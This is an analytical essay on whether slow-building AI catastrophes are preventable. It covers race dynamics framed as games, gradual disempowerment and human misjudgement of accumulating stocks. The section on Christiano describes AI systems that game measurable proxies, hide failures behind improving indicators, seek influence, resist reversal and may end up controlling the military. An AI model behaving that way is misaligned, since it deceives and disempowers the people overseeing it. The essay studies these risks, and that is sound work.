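# Preventability and Collective Action in Slow-Building Catastrophic Risks from AI

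## The argument that slow-building disasters are prevented

A slow-building risk is one whose harm accumulates over years through many separate decisions. Air pollution is a familiar example, because it does great damage even though each car or chimney adds little. The harm from a decisive risk would come in a single sudden event. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) who discuss catastrophe mostly mean the decisive kind, and the standard scenario is a rapid takeover by a system that its makers cannot control.

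*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that AI could also lead slowly to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative hypothesis" is that smaller disruptions caused by AI wear down institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. The collapse itself may still be quick, so a society could become fragile over twenty years and then fall apart in a month.

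Many people find slow-building catastrophes less frightening because they think that long notice gives people time to react and that people do react. Their claim is about preventability, which is how likely the people able to avert a harm are to do so in time, given what they know, want and can do. The argument has four premises.

1. Early signs: the harm accumulates slowly, so signs of it come before ruin.
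2. Awareness: the people who could stop it see those signs.
3. Shared stake: those people would suffer too, so they want it to stop.
4. Ability: they are able to stop it, jointly if need be.

Anyone who accepts all four premises will struggle to explain how the disaster could still happen, except through bad luck. But slowness by itself supports only the premise about early signs, so the other three need separate arguments.

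Early signs of harm help only if they appear before the point of no return, after which stopping the cause no longer prevents the catastrophe. The feedback delay is the time between a decision and the moment its harm becomes visible to those who could change course. If this delay is ten years and the point of no return comes after eight, the signs come too late, even though the process is slow by ordinary standards. For a decisive risk there may be no gradual signs at all, and an optimist has to count on a warning shot, a limited and visible incident that reveals the larger danger before it arrives.

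### Adams's law and Schubert's bias

The argument circulates mostly in informal writing. Its boldest version comes from Scott Adams, the cartoonist behind *Dilbert*, who called it the law of slow-moving disasters. It holds that whenever humanity sees such a disaster approaching, "we find a way to avoid it" (quoted by a reader in the discussion under Stefan Schubert's 2016 essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*). As support, Adams listed expected disasters that had not happened, including mass famine, nuclear war and the end of oil.

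Adams also applied the law to AI. *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"* recounts its author's phone interview with Adams, who called the Singularity (the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence) very probable. He expected it to turn out all right because "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed".

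Taken literally, this is a universal claim, so one counterexample refutes it. Readers of the review proposed tobacco and overfishing, among others. Another reader objected that nobody had defined "fixed in time". Smoking, for example, might count as fixed once death rates fall in rich countries, or only once they fall worldwide. A commenter replied that, at a minimum, a problem that is still getting worse has not been fixed, whatever the deadline. That seems right, and by the commenter's account smoking failed this test, because the number of smokers worldwide was still rising some six decades after researchers had established that tobacco kills. A defender of the law can still say that people had not really seen the disaster coming, which is the law's other condition. But the law can't be used to predict anything if every disaster that strikes is counted as unseen because it struck.

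Schubert makes the more modest claim that forecasters tend to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can foresee. He calls this sleepwalk bias because, in such forecasts, people sleepwalk into disaster. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a revolution, and the fear of mass computer failure in the year 2000.

Schubert gives two causes. The first is that working out how millions of people will respond to a trend, and change it, is harder than extending the trend. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. Suppose an engineer reports that a dam will fail if the owner neglects it, and a newspaper prints only that the dam will fail. The engineer knows that the owner will probably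 send a repair crew, but the newspaper doesn't mention this. Schubert thinks that speakers themselves switch between the two meanings, so their statements are too pessimistic when read as predictions. He adds that some may choose the more pessimistic form because it moves people more.

When the reader brought up Adams, Schubert distinguished their positions. Adams had made a claim about how things turn out, all things considered, while Schubert had made a pro tanto claim, one that counts in a certain direction but that other reasons may outweigh. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 20%. Schubert's essay gives her a reason to lower that, perhaps to 15%. If she then learns that the damage is hard to observe and that bitter rivals are causing it, she may reasonably raise her estimate to 30%, which is consistent with Schubert's position. Under Adams's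 law, she should lower it to roughly zero as soon as the disaster is in plain view. Schubert allowed that stronger considerations might leave people too optimistic about existential risk overall, and he warned against using the bias as an excuse to do less about it.

The evidence for the bias is not very strong so far. Schubert argued from examples, and a commenter pointed out that a real test would need a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, which is hard to assemble. Schubert also thought that people who study existential risk professionally might have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it.

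In April 2016, after reading the comments, Schubert added five conditions under which people are more likely to sleepwalk. He sorted them into two groups: trouble observing the disaster in time and trouble acting on it. The right-hand column below matches the conditions to the four premises, which Schubert did not do.

| Sleepwalking is more likely if | Schubert's example | Premise in trouble |
|---|---|---|
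| the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react | none | early signs |
| nobody can be sure it will come, or those who could act cannot easily observe it | the financial crisis; possibly artificial general intelligence (AGI) | early signs, awareness |
| people can see it, but it is not vivid enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns | climate change | shared stake |
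| conflicts or free-riding are hard to overcome | the First World War; climate change | ability |
| the problem is technically harder than people first thought | none | ability |

AGI, in the second row, means AI that matches human ability in all areas. The essay containing the optimists' most careful argument therefore lists AGI as "possibly" one of the cases where that argument is weak. Schubert also guessed that forecasters do not distinguish enough between situations that invite sleepwalking and those that do not. If so, they underestimate the risk in the first kind and overestimate it in the second. Knowing that forecasters are too gloomy on average would then be little help in judging a particular risk until someone had worked out which kind it was.

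The list doesn't include disasters that spare the people who make the decisions. Such a disaster is the most direct way for the shared-stake premise to fail. Free-riding is similar, but it can keep a group from preventing a disaster even when every member would suffer from it. Explaining why takes some arithmetic.

### Why a shared wish to stop may not be enough

A company that releases a risky product keeps the revenue, while everyone shares the danger. Economists call the part of an action's harm or benefit that falls on other people an externality. The possible harm that would fall on a decision-maker who helps to cause it is that person's personal exposure. When the harm to others is large and personal exposure is small, a decision can make sense for the person making it even though it is terrible overall.

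Safety from a global catastrophe is also a public good. It is not excludable, because nobody can supply it only to those who pay, and it is not rivalrous, because one person's benefit from it leaves no less for others. According to *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a summary of a paper de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, private and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable, since suppliers can limit its use to those who have paid. But a developer that pays for caution also protects reckless competitors that pay nothing.

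The result can be a collective-action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had held back together. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes cases where individual and collective interests diverge, such as adversarial competition over AI, from cases where they converge, such as agreeing on a common technical platform. It adds that AI races are not necessarily dangerous and might bring useful systems sooner. The danger arises when the interest in speed conflicts with the interest in safety.

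Take two developers, A and B. Each can hold back, which means going slowly and paying for safety work, or race. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

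Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working with the RAND Corporation, studied this structure in 1950. The entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1997) gives its general form as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the payoff to the "sucker" who cooperates alone. According to the entry, each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to hold. The result doesn't depend on malice or ignorance of the danger.

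A small change in the ranking gives the assurance game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only difference is that mutual restraint is now each player's best outcome and racing alone is second best. A's best choice therefore depends on what B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so A should hold back. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing, so A should race. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its move alone. A reference page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, likewise shows two such outcomes in the closely related stag hunt and one in the prisoner's dilemma.

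In the assurance game, whether A should hold back depends on p, the chance that B holds back. If the payoffs are treated as amounts rather than just rankings, A expects 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one half. Equivalently, A should hold back as long as replacement, the chance that a rival takes the same risk anyway if A holds back, is below one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 1 + 2p from holding back and 2 + 2p from racing, so racing is better by one point whatever the value of p.

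This is a serious problem for the shared-stake premise. Both developers want the race to stop in the sense that they prefer joint restraint to a joint race, by 3 to 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and by 4 to 2 in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma they race anyway. The key question is whether a developer would do better by racing alone than under joint restraint. If racing alone carries a high enough chance of ruining the racer too, it becomes the worse option of the two, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Knowing that a developer dislikes catastrophe in general isn't enough to establish that its own risk is that high.

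Disasters are harder to prevent when more developers are involved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the logic of collective action has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose that ten developers can each gain 4 by racing, and that each one's racing does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over all ten. A developer that races gains 4 and bears 1 unit of the harm it causes, so racing leaves it 3 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten race, each gains 4 and bears 10, ending up at −6, when each would have been at zero if none had raced. With only two developers, each would bear 5 units of its own harm for a gain of 4, so it would hold back out of self-interest. Extinction can't be divided into shares, but the reasoning is much the same with probabilities, because each racer adds a little to everyone's chance of dying,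 including its own. *The Free Rider Problem* gives the everyday example of clean air, where one person's polluting less makes too little difference for anyone to notice, including that person.

The ability premise therefore requires more than its wording suggests. For people to be able to act "jointly if need be", they must either be in an assurance game with enough trust, or something must change the payoffs, such as a law with penalties. Repetition may also help. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played only once.

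### Which premise each objection attacks

Objections about time challenge the premise of early signs. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says bluntly that if people put off preparing until a superintelligence is already trying to kill them, they will be too late. That worry is mainly about decisive risk. For a slow-building risk, the critic would need to argue that feedback takes longer to arrive than the time available. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal site, comes closer to this argument. It claims that depleting resources, repeated interactions and visible consequences make other dilemmas manageable, but that with AGI these are absent or work too slowly. A lack of visible consequences would undermine the early signs, and people would be less able to cooperate without repeated interactions.

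Other critics accept that there will be warning signs but doubt that the right people will notice them. *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence) is sceptical that a consensus about the danger will form before catastrophe, partly because a lack of consensus would suit the laboratories' business goals. On this view, the rewards that make racing attractive also make it comfortable to believe that racing is safe.

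Other objections dispute the premise that people who see a slow disaster coming will want to prevent it. A report on slow threats from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, takes nearly the opposite view to Adams. It holds that slow problems seldom galvanize people even when they attract attention, because human brains did not evolve to notice and respond to large, slow-moving threats. If that is correct, slowness helps with the early signs but hurts at the next two steps, and the net effect could go either way. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, complains that societies have identified the risk from AI but barely take it seriously, whereas climate change has an international scientific panel, a treaty and hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. Chatonsky also says that forty years of climate effort have not been enough, so the comparison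 offers optimists limited comfort. Externalities are another reason to doubt the premise, since the people who decide may care a great deal about harm to themselves but expect most of the harm to fall on others.

The ability premise faces a technical objection and a political one. The technical objection is that even a united and frightened humanity could fail to find a way to make the systems safe. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* illustrates the political objection. It criticizes an open letter calling for guardrails, signed by executives and co-founders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among others, for asking everyone to act immediately without giving anyone a specific obligation. Executives who sign such a letter have presumably seen the warning signs, and they may sincerely want the danger to pass. But if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, more evidence of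 danger would not help them much. They would need an arrangement that let each company slow down without handing the lead to the others.

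## How harm from AI could build up slowly

Companies that agree to slow down together need to know what they are trying to avoid. This is easy enough to state for a decisive risk but harder for a slow-building one, because most of the people who contribute to it have never built an AI system. The three most discussed accounts of how a slow-building risk might happen differ on what accumulates, who makes the decisions, and when it is too late.

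### Steering by what people can measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure success. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

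Institutions already lean towards the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning makes this worse because it tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps whatever scores well. Suppose a police force wants less burglary and uses the number of complaints as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it cares about. Complaints fall when officers catch burglars, but also when the complaint form gets longer or residents decide that reporting is pointless. A police chief who tried five policies would probably notice if one of them lowered complaints without reducing burglary, but a system that searches through millions of tactics may find some that do this too subtly for anyone to notice.

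Christiano expects the same thing to happen in many places at once. Companies that pursue profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Advisers falsely persuade investors that their money is changing the world. Legislators pass laws that appear to solve problems. For a while, people spot the failures, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the system gets more complicated, correcting the proxies becomes too hard for unaided people, so they hand that job to machine learning too, which also relies on a proxy.

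People gradually lose control over events as more of what happens in the world results from optimization for measurable targets and less from what people intended. Managers, investors, police chiefs and legislators make the decisions, each adopting a tool that does better on the measure in use. Some governments may slow this process, but Christiano thinks they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily, so states that hold back risk being replaced by competitors, just as companies do.

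This account casts doubt on the awareness premise. Christiano doubts that there will be a discrete moment when people broadly agree that things have gone wrong, because they really will be getting richer for a while. Looking prosperous is also one of the easily measured goals, so the systems keep getting better at raising the same indicators that people would check for trouble. There can still be a point of no return that nobody sees. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated the world's work. Once that has happened, the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse it, and almost none of them would want it reversed.

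The second half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that seek influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown, so a slow-building risk can turn into a decisive one. A commenter objected that his wording leads readers to imagine a future without robot armies seizing control, whereas the commenter thought AI systems with bad goals would end up controlling the military. If the commenter is right, the gradual loss of human control may end in violence.

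### Fragility and the final shock

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, fragility builds up before a collapse that everyone can see. She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another, to trace a disaster through four stages. It starts with a small disturbance, such as an error in one AI model. The error spreads to other systems that use the model's output, and it grows as they build on the flawed result. Past some threshold, the network shifts abruptly into a different state. Electrical grids can fail in a similar way, when the loss of one power station overloads others.

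Slowly building harm is hard to notice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100. Each disruption from AI reduces that capacity by 5 units, and repairs restore 3 units before the next one. After 40 disruptions, the capacity is down to 20, and a shock of 30, which the society would once have survived, makes it collapse. The repairs seemed to be working at every stage because they fixed most of the damage. Kasirzadeh's sketch of the path has the same pattern, with local recoveries on a worsening trend.

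Kasirzadeh's thought experiment is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated content has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments have expanded surveillance, and citizens have lost trust in them. She argues that these problems make one another worse, even if a healthy society could cope with each of them separately. Developers supply the tools for all of this but make few of the harmful choices themselves. Those choices come mostly from employers who automate, manufacturers who sell insecure devices, governments that buy surveillance systems, and criminals.

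In the invented example, a society reaches the point of no return when it can no longer rebuild its capacity before a shock it cannot absorb. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to find where real thresholds lie, so a government could know about every cyberattack and every layoff without knowing whether its society was at 80 or at 25. The scenario also can't give a probability, because it describes only one path that a collapse might take.

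### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. According to the paper, the larger reason is that these systems need people to function, and so cannot neglect them too badly for too long. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

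In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies supply coffee because people have wages to spend on it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order. Governments had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, since ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

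AI weakens all of these dependencies if it can do the work, staff the security forces and spread the ideas. A strike does not threaten an employer who can replace the strikers with software. Consumers who boycott a company matter less as their share of total spending shrinks. Voters still elect politicians, but those politicians rely on AI to decide what to legislate and even to work out what the law is, and the state no longer depends on the voters' taxes.

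Harm from AI could build up through a chain of decisions without anyone intending it. For example, an accounting firm charges 100 for a job that costs it 60 in wages and 30 in other expenses. A rival finds an AI system that does the staff's work for 20, which lowers its total cost to 50, and it cuts its price to 80. The first firm will lose its clients if it doesn't match that price, but if it does so and keeps its staff, it will lose 10 on every job. Its managers therefore replace their staff with AI, even if they are fond of them.

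Clients are happy to pay less. Investors move their money to the firms that have switched to AI, as they should if they manage other people's pensions. Students see fewer openings and stop training as accountants, so if a firm later reverses the switch, it will find fewer people to hire. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

As AI replaces workers in more trades, wages shrink and the government collects less income tax. It taxes the profits from AI instead and pays a basic income to people who have lost their jobs. This is humane and probably popular, but it leaves households dependent on the state for money when the state no longer needs their work or taxes. If a later government wants to cut the payments or postpone an election, citizens can't put pressure on it by withholding either.

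Everyone in this chain acted sensibly, and the government was kind. The loss of leverage was an externality of each decision, too small for any one manager or client to take into account. Kulveit and colleagues consider the last step the most important and use it as an example of shifting the burden. The state repairs the harm done by the economy, but this makes people more dependent on the state's good behavior just as its reasons to behave well are weakening. They also expect resistance to laws that would break the chain earlier, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying.

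On this account, the point of no return comes when people have too little leverage left in any one system to repair the others. People need not be poor by then. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and the economy could appear to be booming, but they lose their say over where the economy and the state are going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

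Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of their citizens' taxes, are a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments funded by AI would likewise lose interest in their citizens' needs, and that they should therefore adopt a tax on AI use before this happens. If so, the deadline for political action comes well before the damage is complete. However, the paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries better illustrate relative disempowerment, since their citizens are fairly comfortable but have little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive large amounts of such income. But Norway still taxes and employs its people,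 so it isn't an example of the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Other recent work disagrees about where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because culture shapes the values people bring to politics, and politics shapes how the economy is regulated. It says that recommendation algorithms on social media have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but its only source for this dates from 2014, too early to establish most of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the AI shapes what these teams produce, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

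### Slow adoption and time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against these stories in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published later that year, restates the thesis that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society. Developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn what the products are good for, and organizations and laws have to change. Each stage takes time and gives someone a chance to intervene. In slides presenting *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and says of catastrophic risks that there is work to do but "we're on track".

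Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. They mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the downsides of not modernizing are obvious. They also think AI's social effects are very hard to predict. In 2025, they pointed out that the expected AI manipulation of elections had not happened, while the harm done by overly flattering chatbots had surprised most observers. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and concede that they should have said more clearly that it matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones.

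The AI Futures Project, known for a scenario of very fast progress called *AI 2027*, rejects both the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly and the claim that strict speed limits hold back its progress in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed, and the effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, the transformation could still differ in kind from those brought by earlier technologies.

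This second reply does more to defend the slow-building accounts, since they already assume gradual change. But slow adoption helps only if institutions use the time. The air traffic control example also gives reason for concern, because an organization that takes decades to adopt a useful tool may take as long to respond to a harmful one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. They still prefer resilience to restricting what companies may release, because they think restrictions would gain a few months at most. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends on a kind of policymaking that, by their own account, the United States does badly.

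Slow adoption also doesn't protect against every part of Kasirzadeh's scenario. According to the same essay, an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to change. Slow adoption in offices and ministries is therefore a better defense against people losing influence to automated institutions than against cyberattacks.

So far the economic data don't settle the dispute. The Knight essay cites the writer Derek Thompson's observation that US growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and even jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation show rising employment and wages. This fits both the view of AI as normal technology and a simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Evidence against mass replacement would have to come from a later stage, if firms still chose to employ people when AI could do most of the work.

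Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they look. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and write "We do not know" about what comes after it. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about a world in which AI can replace people in almost every role, so both groups could be right about different periods.

### Resistance and reversal

A different complaint is that the people in these stories are too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, which may reverse a trend that looked unstoppable. Schubert traced sleepwalk bias partly to the same neglect of how people respond.

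The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss countermeasures, including redistribution, regulation of culture and stronger democratic controls, but mostly to explain how each could backfire, which doesn't mean that it usually would. For example, they point out the danger of relying on basic income payments that a government can withdraw, but they don't settle whether people could secure an income in some safer way. Christiano's story does include resistance from populist movements and from states that try to stop, but he expects the movements to be badly directed and the states to lose out to their rivals.

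Jedlička instead expects major social conflict as people react to the prospect of advanced AI, possibly before it arrives. That conflict might stop gradual disempowerment, or it might be the shock that a fragile society in Kasirzadeh's scenario cannot absorb.

Critics can argue that even if resistance came late, people could undo the damage, since firms can rehire and legislatures can repeal laws, and that a harm people can undo is not an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a suitably high standard for the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans, requiring both that they lose meaningful influence and that they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. It adds that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. Showing that people would rely heavily on AI, or even that they would have little influence for a generation, therefore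 does not establish that they would be permanently disempowered.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that past societies recovered from terrible governments because those governments still needed people. A regime that starved its population eventually ran short of workers and loyal soldiers, and an automated regime would not. This is a good reason to think the end state would be permanent if it came about. The argument is less convincing about the years before, when people could still turn back, though doing so would get harder over time. The accounting firm could rehire its staff after two years without much trouble, but after twenty it might have to wait for someone to train a new generation, while competing with firms that had never stopped using AI.

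The harm is catastrophic only if people let that period pass without acting, so they would need a way to tell how far the process had gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much of the most widely consumed content comes from humans. They acknowledge that measuring the loss of human influence will be difficult, partly because there is no outside standard for judging how well many societal systems serve people.

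## The delay between cause, visible harm and response

Even a perfect measure of lost human influence would be little use if people needed longer to respond than the process left them. When people wait for visible harm before they act, they can prevent a catastrophe only if

F + R < T

F is the feedback delay, R is the response time (from the first visible harm until people have stopped the cause), and T is the time from the original decision to the point of no return. Suppose the harm becomes visible after three years and a legislature needs four more to stop the cause. If the point of no return comes at year six, the response is a year late despite three years of warning.

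People who act on a forecast can start before harm appears, so for them F is zero or negative. Engineers do this when they reinforce a dam that has never leaked. Much therefore depends on whether people trust a forecast enough to act on it, and whether they realize how long the harm will keep growing after they act.

### Why harm can keep rising after people cut its cause

Many slow-building harms are stocks, meaning quantities that pile up over time. A stock keeps growing as long as its inflow exceeds its outflow, even if the inflow is shrinking.

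Suppose a 100-litre tub contains 40 litres of water. Water flows in at 10 litres a minute and drains at 4, so the tub will start to overflow after ten minutes. Halving the inflow would slow the rise but not stop it. After five minutes, when the tub holds 70 litres, someone starts to close a stiff tap, which cuts the inflow by 1 litre a minute immediately and by another litre a minute after each further minute. The water rises by 5 litres, then by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and levels off at 85. If the person instead starts when the tub holds 88 litres, the same 15-litre rise makes it overflow. To prevent that, the person has to start by the time the tub holds 85 litres, before any water has spilled.

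The accounting profession in the earlier example works the same way. If 10,000 accountants leave each year and 2,000 newcomers join, the profession shrinks by 8,000 a year. A law that halved departures would look like a great success, but the profession would still shrink by 3,000 a year.

The problem is worse when the cause is growing. If the cause doubles every d months and the response takes R months, the cause will have grown by a factor of 2^(R/d) by the time the response takes effect. With a doubling time of 4 months and a response time of 24 months, the cause doubles six times and becomes 64 times larger. With a doubling time of 7 months and the same response time, the factor is about 11. These figures illustrate lag but don't measure danger, because 64 times as much of the cause might do far less or far more than 64 times the harm.

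The formula implies that better detection gains little time against exponential growth. Detecting the problem at half the size gains one doubling time, which is 4 months in the faster case. Cutting the response time from 24 months to 12 helps much more, because it reduces the growth factor from 64 to 8.

### How well people judge accumulation

In surveys, most Americans said that climate change posed serious risks, but also that large cuts in emissions could wait until there was more evidence of harm. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) suspected that people hold both views because they misunderstand how stocks, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, build up. Waiting would be reasonable if the harm stopped growing soon after emissions began to fall.

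In one study, two researchers asked 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology how emissions would have to change for the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere to level off. Emissions were then about twice the rate at which the gases left the atmosphere, so they would have to fall until the two rates were equal. Most of the students thought the amount could level off while emissions stayed above removal. The researchers suggest that such mistakes may explain low support for climate policy better than uncertainty or impatience about the future does. This goes beyond their data, because they studied students' reasoning and not how people vote. But the average voter has less mathematical training than these students, so such mistakes may be at least as common among voters.

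The climate is complicated, so the students might have gone wrong for some other reason. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, used a department store instead. A graph showed how many people entered and left the store each minute for half an hour. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that, so the store was fullest at minute 13. The participants were 173 students in a graduate course at MIT, all of whom had taken calculus. When asked in which minute the most people entered, 96% answered correctly. Only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answer for when the store was fullest, which 29% gave, was the minute when arrivals most exceeded departures.

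Cronin and colleagues then tried to prevent the mistake by cutting the data to 12 minutes and giving each of 271 students a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a written description. Bar graphs may have helped a little: 69% of students who saw one identified the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 52% of those who saw a line graph, but the difference was only marginally significant. The table and the text did no better than the graphs. Changing the scenario from a store to a bathtub or a pair of cars made no significant difference either, but each group had only 13 to 18 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

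In another experiment, some students could leave once they had answered every question correctly, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16% of them found the fullest minute, against 19% of students who had no such incentive. The experimenter told the motivated group which answers were wrong and let them try again. By the sixth attempt, 81% had found the fullest minute, and the rest had still not found it when the hour ended. On average, students needed 4.6 attempts to correctly answer both questions about the number of people in the store. So people learn from feedback, but a society approaching a point of no return may not get a second attempt.

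Some people struggled to add up even a constant flow. The researchers asked 37 undergraduates to imagine a store that started empty, with 10 people entering and 5 leaving each minute, and to write down how many were inside after each of five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, mostly by writing 5 every time.

When another 282 MIT students drew the number of people in the store as a curve, 71% of the wrong drawings had exactly the same shape as the inflow or the net inflow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the tendency to expect a stock to follow the same pattern as the flow into it. Someone who relies on it will assume that harm starts to fall as soon as its cause does, and will see little risk in waiting.

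There is some dispute about how much the mistake reflects a lack of understanding. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the standard problems may hide what people understand, because they also test skills such as reading coordinate systems. The poor results with written descriptions count against this, although a paragraph listing 24 numbers is not a natural way to describe a shop. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* found the same failure among 400 participants, as well as several variables that influence how people answer. The mistake is common, but how often people make it probably depends on how the question is presented.

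Exponential growth makes the judgement harder still. Dutt and Gonzalez (2011) illustrate this with the legend of a king who agrees to pay for an invention in rice, with the grains doubling on each successive square of a chessboard. At 60 grains to the gram, the last square alone would need more than 150 billion tonnes. Dutt and Gonzalez say there is growing evidence that a large majority of adults fail to foresee such effects.

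None of these participants had advisers. Governments employ people who know that a smaller deficit still adds to the national debt, and AI developers employ many people who are used to thinking about exponential growth. Such expertise should help with the forecast, but it helps less with the response if politicians need support from voters who expect the harm to fall as soon as the growth slows.

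### A fishery with a single owner

The usual explanation for overfishing is a collective-action problem among boat owners. Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, tested whether people would manage a fishery well without that problem. Eighty-three people, mostly from Norway's fishing sector, each ran a simulated fishery that nobody had fished before. Each had exclusive rights to the fish, so any they left in the sea would still be theirs the following year.

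They consistently bought too many boats anyway. On average, they ended up with 60% more capacity than they needed and reduced the fish stock to 15% below its best level.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a sensible owner could buy too many boats. A fishery holds 1,000 tonnes of fish, which can replace at most 100 tonnes a year. Each boat catches 10 tonnes a year, so the fishery can support ten boats. An owner who buys sixteen catches 160 tonnes in the first year. Catches stay high for some time because the fishery started with so many fish, and the boats look like a good investment. By the time catches fall, the owner has already paid for all sixteen.

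Moxnes suggests that his subjects probably misperceived feedback in this way. If so, the experiment is important to the argument about preventability, because each subject bore all the harm they caused and had no rivals to replace them or negotiate with. The shared-stake and ability premises held as well as they ever could, yet people who knew the industry still damaged their own resource. Solving the collective-action problem among AI developers would therefore not be enough if the developers, or the governments supervising them, misread the delays.

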